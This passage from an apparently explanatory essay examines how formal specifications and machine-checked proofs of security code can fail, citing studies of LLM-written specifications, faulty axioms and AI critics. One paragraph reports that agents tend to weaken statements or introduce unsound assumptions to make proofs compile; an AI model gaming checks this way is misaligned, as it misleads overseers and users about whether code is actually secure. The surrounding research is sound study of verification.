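Signal would have to release an urgent security fix before anyone could update the proof, but the published specification would still help developers check the fix at release. They could ask the agents to prove the authentication theorem for the repaired program. A proof that the theorem fails, like those for the two restored bugs, would show that the repair was incomplete.

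## Who writes and checks the specification

Experts reviewed the statements about Signal before any agent tried to prove them. Few teams that write login code have access to such reviewers. Some advocates of formal verification argue that proof should now replace much software patching, but their argument depends on the quality of the specifications those teams would write.

### Proof instead of patches

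Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI systems find bugs faster than developers can patch them, and that AI makes proofs easy to produce. It concludes that developers should prove critical code correct before release instead of waiting for someone to break it.

As evidence for the claim about patching, Galois cites Mozilla, whose engineers used Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in a month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can use the same models, and they need only one exploitable bug. But Mozilla did fix the bugs it found, so the example shows a well-staffed team keeping up. Microsoft is better evidence because it could not fix Mythos's findings fast enough. OpenSSL is also better evidence, because the small overlap between the flaws that different searchers found suggests that many remain.

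Kleppmann argued in December 2025 that, for most systems, bugs had cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them, perhaps partly because users bear the cost of the bugs. Cheap proofs would change this. Because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof a model writes, developers could eventually stop reading AI-written code, just as they don't read the machine code that a compiler produces. The argument about cost has held up well. The SymCrypt proofs cost a few dollars per line of Rust, while the seL4 proof took half a person-day per line of C.

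Tolmach and Klaus object that making proofs easier to produce doesn't settle what to prove. Their example is a queue that several threads share. Before anyone can prove it correct, someone has to decide whether the important property is memory safety or the order in which items leave, and whether memory can run out. Similarly, before anyone can prove the toy function `verify` correct, someone has to decide whether it must take the same time to reject every wrong tag, whether it or its caller counts failed attempts, and what it returns if the hash routine runs out of memory.

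NIST's standard for HMAC answers many such questions. Login code has general guidance, such as the rule that a service should accept only tokens meant for it, but no published standard lists which devices a particular company lets skip a second check, or who may reset a password. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) reports that even among the firm's audit clients, not all projects have a full specification or a well-defined attacker to prove security against. Many of these clients build cryptographic protocols, where written specifications are probably more common than in ordinary login code. Clients' code also changes often during development, and an audit lasts only a few weeks. Least Authority therefore uses formal methods mainly to find faults, and warns that advertising these methods as high assurance can create false confidence.

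Slow adoption is another obstacle. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS that researchers developed over ten years but few people use, partly because its interface differs so much from OpenSSL's that developers would have to rewrite their applications. HACL*, which was easier to copy into other products, has been adopted much more widely. The essay also estimates that verifying 100,000 lines of code would take 200 person-years even if AI made the work ten times faster. That estimate already looks out of date, since five specialists directed the Signal proofs in four weeks. But faster proofs don't make interfaces compatible, and the maintainers of OpenSSL would still bear most of the cost of a verified version that benefits everyone.

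Kleppmann expects the culture of software engineering to become the limiting factor. He considers specifications a manageable difficulty because writing one is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. That is true, but a checker that catches mistakes in a proof will usually miss mistakes in the specification. The HACL* developers had to patch proved code twice because its specifications were wrong, so Galois' promise that proof will be "the last patch you need" is too strong.

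### Four faulty specifications for `verify`

A specification can be too weak, allowing behavior that nobody wants. For example, a `verify` that always returns true satisfies the one-sided specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes less obvious omissions, including a post-quantum encoder that was correct for only one parameter set and a key derivation that passed every proof obligation even though its parts were transposed. Similarly, if `verify` swapped the key and the message when computing the MAC, the proof would still succeed if the specification required only that the MAC be 32 bytes long and depend on both inputs.

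**Trivially true.** A theorem of the form "if the conditions hold, the code is correct" is true of any code if the conditions can never hold. Suppose a team shortens its tags from 32 bytes to 16 and adds the new length to the contract without deleting the old one:

for all k, m, t: (len(t) = 32 and len(t) = 16) ⇒ (verify(k, m, t) = true ⇔ t = MAC(k, m))

No tag has both lengths, so even a `verify` that accepts everything satisfies this. Tolmach and Klaus cite a similar case from a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues. The researchers gave a model called Kimina a deliberately wrong step to translate into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). Kimina's translation made x a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false step became provable.

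**Inconsistent.** Here the axioms contradict each other. An engineer might try to express the security of the MAC by adding the axiom that different messages always have different tags:

for all k, m, m′: MAC(k, m) = MAC(k, m′) ⇒ m = m′

An axiom that different messages always have different tags is false. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible 32-byte tags and far more possible messages, so some messages must share a tag. Cryptographers assume only that nobody can feasibly find such a pair. The axiom contradicts the rule that every tag has 32 bytes. One of the axioms invented in CryptoProver's early run also produced a contradiction. Contradictory axioms undermine every theorem that can use them, whereas an impossible condition undermines only the theorem that contains it.

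A specification that copies a standard exactly also copies its mistakes. Suppose a company's standard says to join a user's name and account number end to end and compute the tag of the result. "ann1" with account 23 and "ann" with account 123 both become "ann123", so the tag for one is also valid for the other. Code that correctly implements the specification will have the same flaw.

Published cryptography has such faults too. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) describes a workflow in which AI agents generate and test possible attacks and a researcher judges the evidence. The workflow found eight published constructions that fail at their stated parameters or do not meet their claims. One is a hash function used for signatures. It gives two readable messages of equal length the same digest, so a signature on one would normally be valid for the other. One recurring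 cause was missing boundaries between joined pieces of data. The weakness in HAWK was also in the published design.

### Checking a specification before relying on it

Where a standard exists, the specification can follow it line by line, with the same names in the same order, so that a reviewer can compare the two. This catches copying mistakes and omissions, but not mistakes in the standard. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) applies the idea between two formal languages. AI agents write each specification in Isabelle, then write a Verus version that mirrors it line by line. People and programs review and test the correspondence, but nobody has proved it.

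If the specification is executable, the team can also run it on test vectors. A single vector could have exposed the faulty decompression formula in libcrux's specification, and test vectors would very likely have exposed the transposed key derivation as well. But they don't reveal missing requirements. NIST's test vectors for HMAC contain only correct tags, so all of them are consistent with the specification that lets `verify` accept everything. Test vectors from a standard also can't reveal an error in the standard itself, because they contain the same error.

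Proving expected properties of the specification goes further. For `verify`, the team could try to prove three statements:

- Some key, message and tag meet the contract's conditions. This fails for the contract with two lengths.
- A function that always returns true violates the specification. This fails for the specification that is too weak.
- Different pairs of name and account number always produce different bytes. This fails for the company's flawed standard.

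The last statement can reveal a fault in the standard, which comparison with the standard cannot do, but someone has to think of that statement. Contradictory axioms make all three tests useless, because any statement can be proved from them. Finding one actual function that satisfies all the axioms rules out a contradiction. No function can satisfy axioms that say a MAC's tags are 32 bytes long and never repeat.

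A related test changes the program slightly and checks that its proof fails. Philipp's agents used it on a verified program that checks the answers of logic solvers. When they swapped the program's exit commands for success and failure, the altered version still passed verification, but it printed "verified" every time it rejected an answer. The theorem covered the checking but not the printed verdict. The agents extended the specification, and such a swap now makes the proof fail.

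People still have to review the specifications. In Philipp's system, a person judges whether each specification matches what they intended, while other AI agents look for counterexamples, which become permanent tests. Like CryptoProver, the system then freezes the specification so that agents cannot weaken it, but Philipp acknowledges that "a wrong specification can be frozen". A specification can also be frozen too early. Ma and colleagues observe that experts may not know which definitions they need until they struggle to express or prove a lemma.

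Even careful people make mistakes in specifications. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 study that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including one of Amazon's encryption libraries.

### Specifications written by language models

If a language model could write both the specification and the proof, small teams might not need experts. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,403 short C programs that people wrote for programming contests, of which 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. The researchers gave three models each program and its problem description, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a specification that the verifier Frama-C could check.

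A good specification of what the problem asks for should fail on a wrong program. These were the results for the 903 wrong programs:

| Outcome | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the requirement, and the proof failed as it should | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Proof failed, but the specification was wrong | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Proof succeeded because the specification copied the program's mistake | 48 | 27 | 36 |
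| Proof succeeded because the specification was too weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Could not be classified | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Invalid syntax | 413 | 176 | 390 |

Each model wrote a good specification for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. The dangerous cases are the 185 in which Frama-C approved a wrong program, about 11% of the specifications with valid syntax. In most of these, the model had described what the program did instead of what the problem asked for. A model that read the faulty `verify` might write that the function accepts a tag if every byte supplied matches the MAC. The proof would then succeed even though the function accepts an empty tag.

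Hiding the program's body from the model is an obvious precaution, but it led to fewer provable specifications. On the correct programs, Frama-C could prove 23% of the specifications that models wrote from the code alone, but only 9% of those written from the description and the function's signature. Wang and colleagues also tried having the model work out the requirement from the description before reading the code. On the wrong programs, this made almost no difference until they added rounds of revision, which raised the share of good specifications from 25% to 29%. GPT-5.5 did best after one round and got worse with further rounds.

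These figures probably understate what current systems can do, because the researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning and newer models exist. The classification depends on running up to 40 test cases per specification, and it agreed only moderately with human judgment. Contest problems also differ from login code, and they come with a complete written description, which login code usually lacks.

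In other tests, too, specifications have looked right without being faithful. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose translations of graduate-level mathematics into Lean compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. They also cite a benchmark in which models' descriptions of real systems scored near 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code. Asked to model one widely used database, Claude produced essentially the textbook version of its algorithm, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to the database itself. Developers who ask a model to specify their login code could likewise get a specification of an ideal login protocol instead of their own code.

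Many evaluations would not detect a specification that is too weak. According to *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), most earlier work judges a specification by whether a given implementation satisfies it, and a specification that requires almost nothing passes that test easily. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) reports that agents tend to weaken statements or introduce unsound assumptions when this makes a proof compile. It recommends that experts control the specification and agents do local proof work.

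Imperfect AI-written models can still be useful for finding bugs. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how auditors at Trail of Bits had agents spend six months building analysis tools and a Lean model for Miden, a virtual machine used with cryptographic proofs. The work produced 95 machine-checked proofs about Miden's core library. The tools also found an unvalidated input that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal funds. A person can confirm such a bug in the real code, so a mistake in the model only wastes some time. If a team uses the model to certify its code, the same mistake could leave users exposed without anyone knowing.

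### AI as a critic

Language models may turn out to be better at criticizing specifications than at writing them, but it is hard to know whether their criticism is right. When an AI system reports a memory error, someone can run the program and see it crash. A reported flaw in a cryptographic proof can't be confirmed that way, because judging it takes expert reasoning about assumptions, attack games and probability bounds. For example, a proof might treat two values as always equal when the scheme makes them equal only with high probability, and someone has to decide whether the difference matters.

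*Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?* (Zhou, 2026) describes A0, a system that Zhou built with several co-authors. A0 replaces the missing signal with three written "books": an audit playbook that guides the search for flaws, an answerbook that lists the known flaws in each case, and a grading playbook that sets out how much credit a finding deserves. When the books don't settle a case, experts decide it and revise the books. The books define the score that a proof-auditing agent should try to earn, so they are themselves a specification, written in ordinary language, and can be incomplete in the same ways. A0's designers therefore treat revision by experts as a permanent part of the system.

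*Agent-Based Auditing of Mathematical Proofs in Research Papers* breaks the task up instead. Its agents map how a paper's definitions, lemmas and theorems depend on one another, then check individual steps, look for hidden assumptions and try to construct counterexamples.

A critic of a machine-checked proof can skip the steps and concentrate on the definitions and assumptions. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers put errors into formal models of a game. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 a faulty model, a valid Lean proof that something was impossible under the model's rules, and access to the real game. Claude had to find a case where the model and the game disagreed. When it also received a list of the rules that the proof relied on, it succeeded in 29 of 42 attempts on one level of the game but only 3 of 21 on another. On the first level, the list helped almost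 as much as telling Claude which rule was wrong. Proof tools can produce such lists automatically, so a team could give one to any critic, human or AI. Claude could also test the model against the real game, whereas critics can test a specification against a login system's intended behavior only if its developers agree on what that is.

*From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to authentication. AI agents designed hardware that checks post-quantum signatures, working from the official standard, and AI reviewers then looked for flaws. The design lacked two kinds of check that the standard requires, similar to those missing from libcrux's ML-DSA code. When simply asked to review the whole design, the reviewers found one omission in three of six sessions and the other in one of six. When the researchers also supplied claims about the design, which pointed toward the flawed parts,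 the reviewers found both omissions in all six sessions. In another test with planted one-line errors, reviewers who knew where to look found the error in all 20 sessions on the signature checker, but in only 3 of 20 on the part that protects keys. On sound code, reviewers raised a false alarm in 3 of 24 sessions.

A model that grades another model's specifications can also miss faults. In a study of Verus specifications that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

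*SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark for repairing real software with proofs, uses AI critics more cautiously. Automatic checks first establish that a specification is consistent, that small changes violate it, and that it holds on the inputs tried so far. Separate AI auditors then challenge the specification on questions those checks cannot settle, including whether it is strong enough and whether it matches the fix requested in the bug report. The researchers record an auditor's report but never treat it alone as a verdict. An auditor can support its objection with a program, which the researchers run. For `verify`, an auditor could submit a version that accepts an empty tag and still satisfies the specification. The proof checker could confirm this, so nobody would have to trust the auditor, but a person would still have to say that an empty tag should be rejected.
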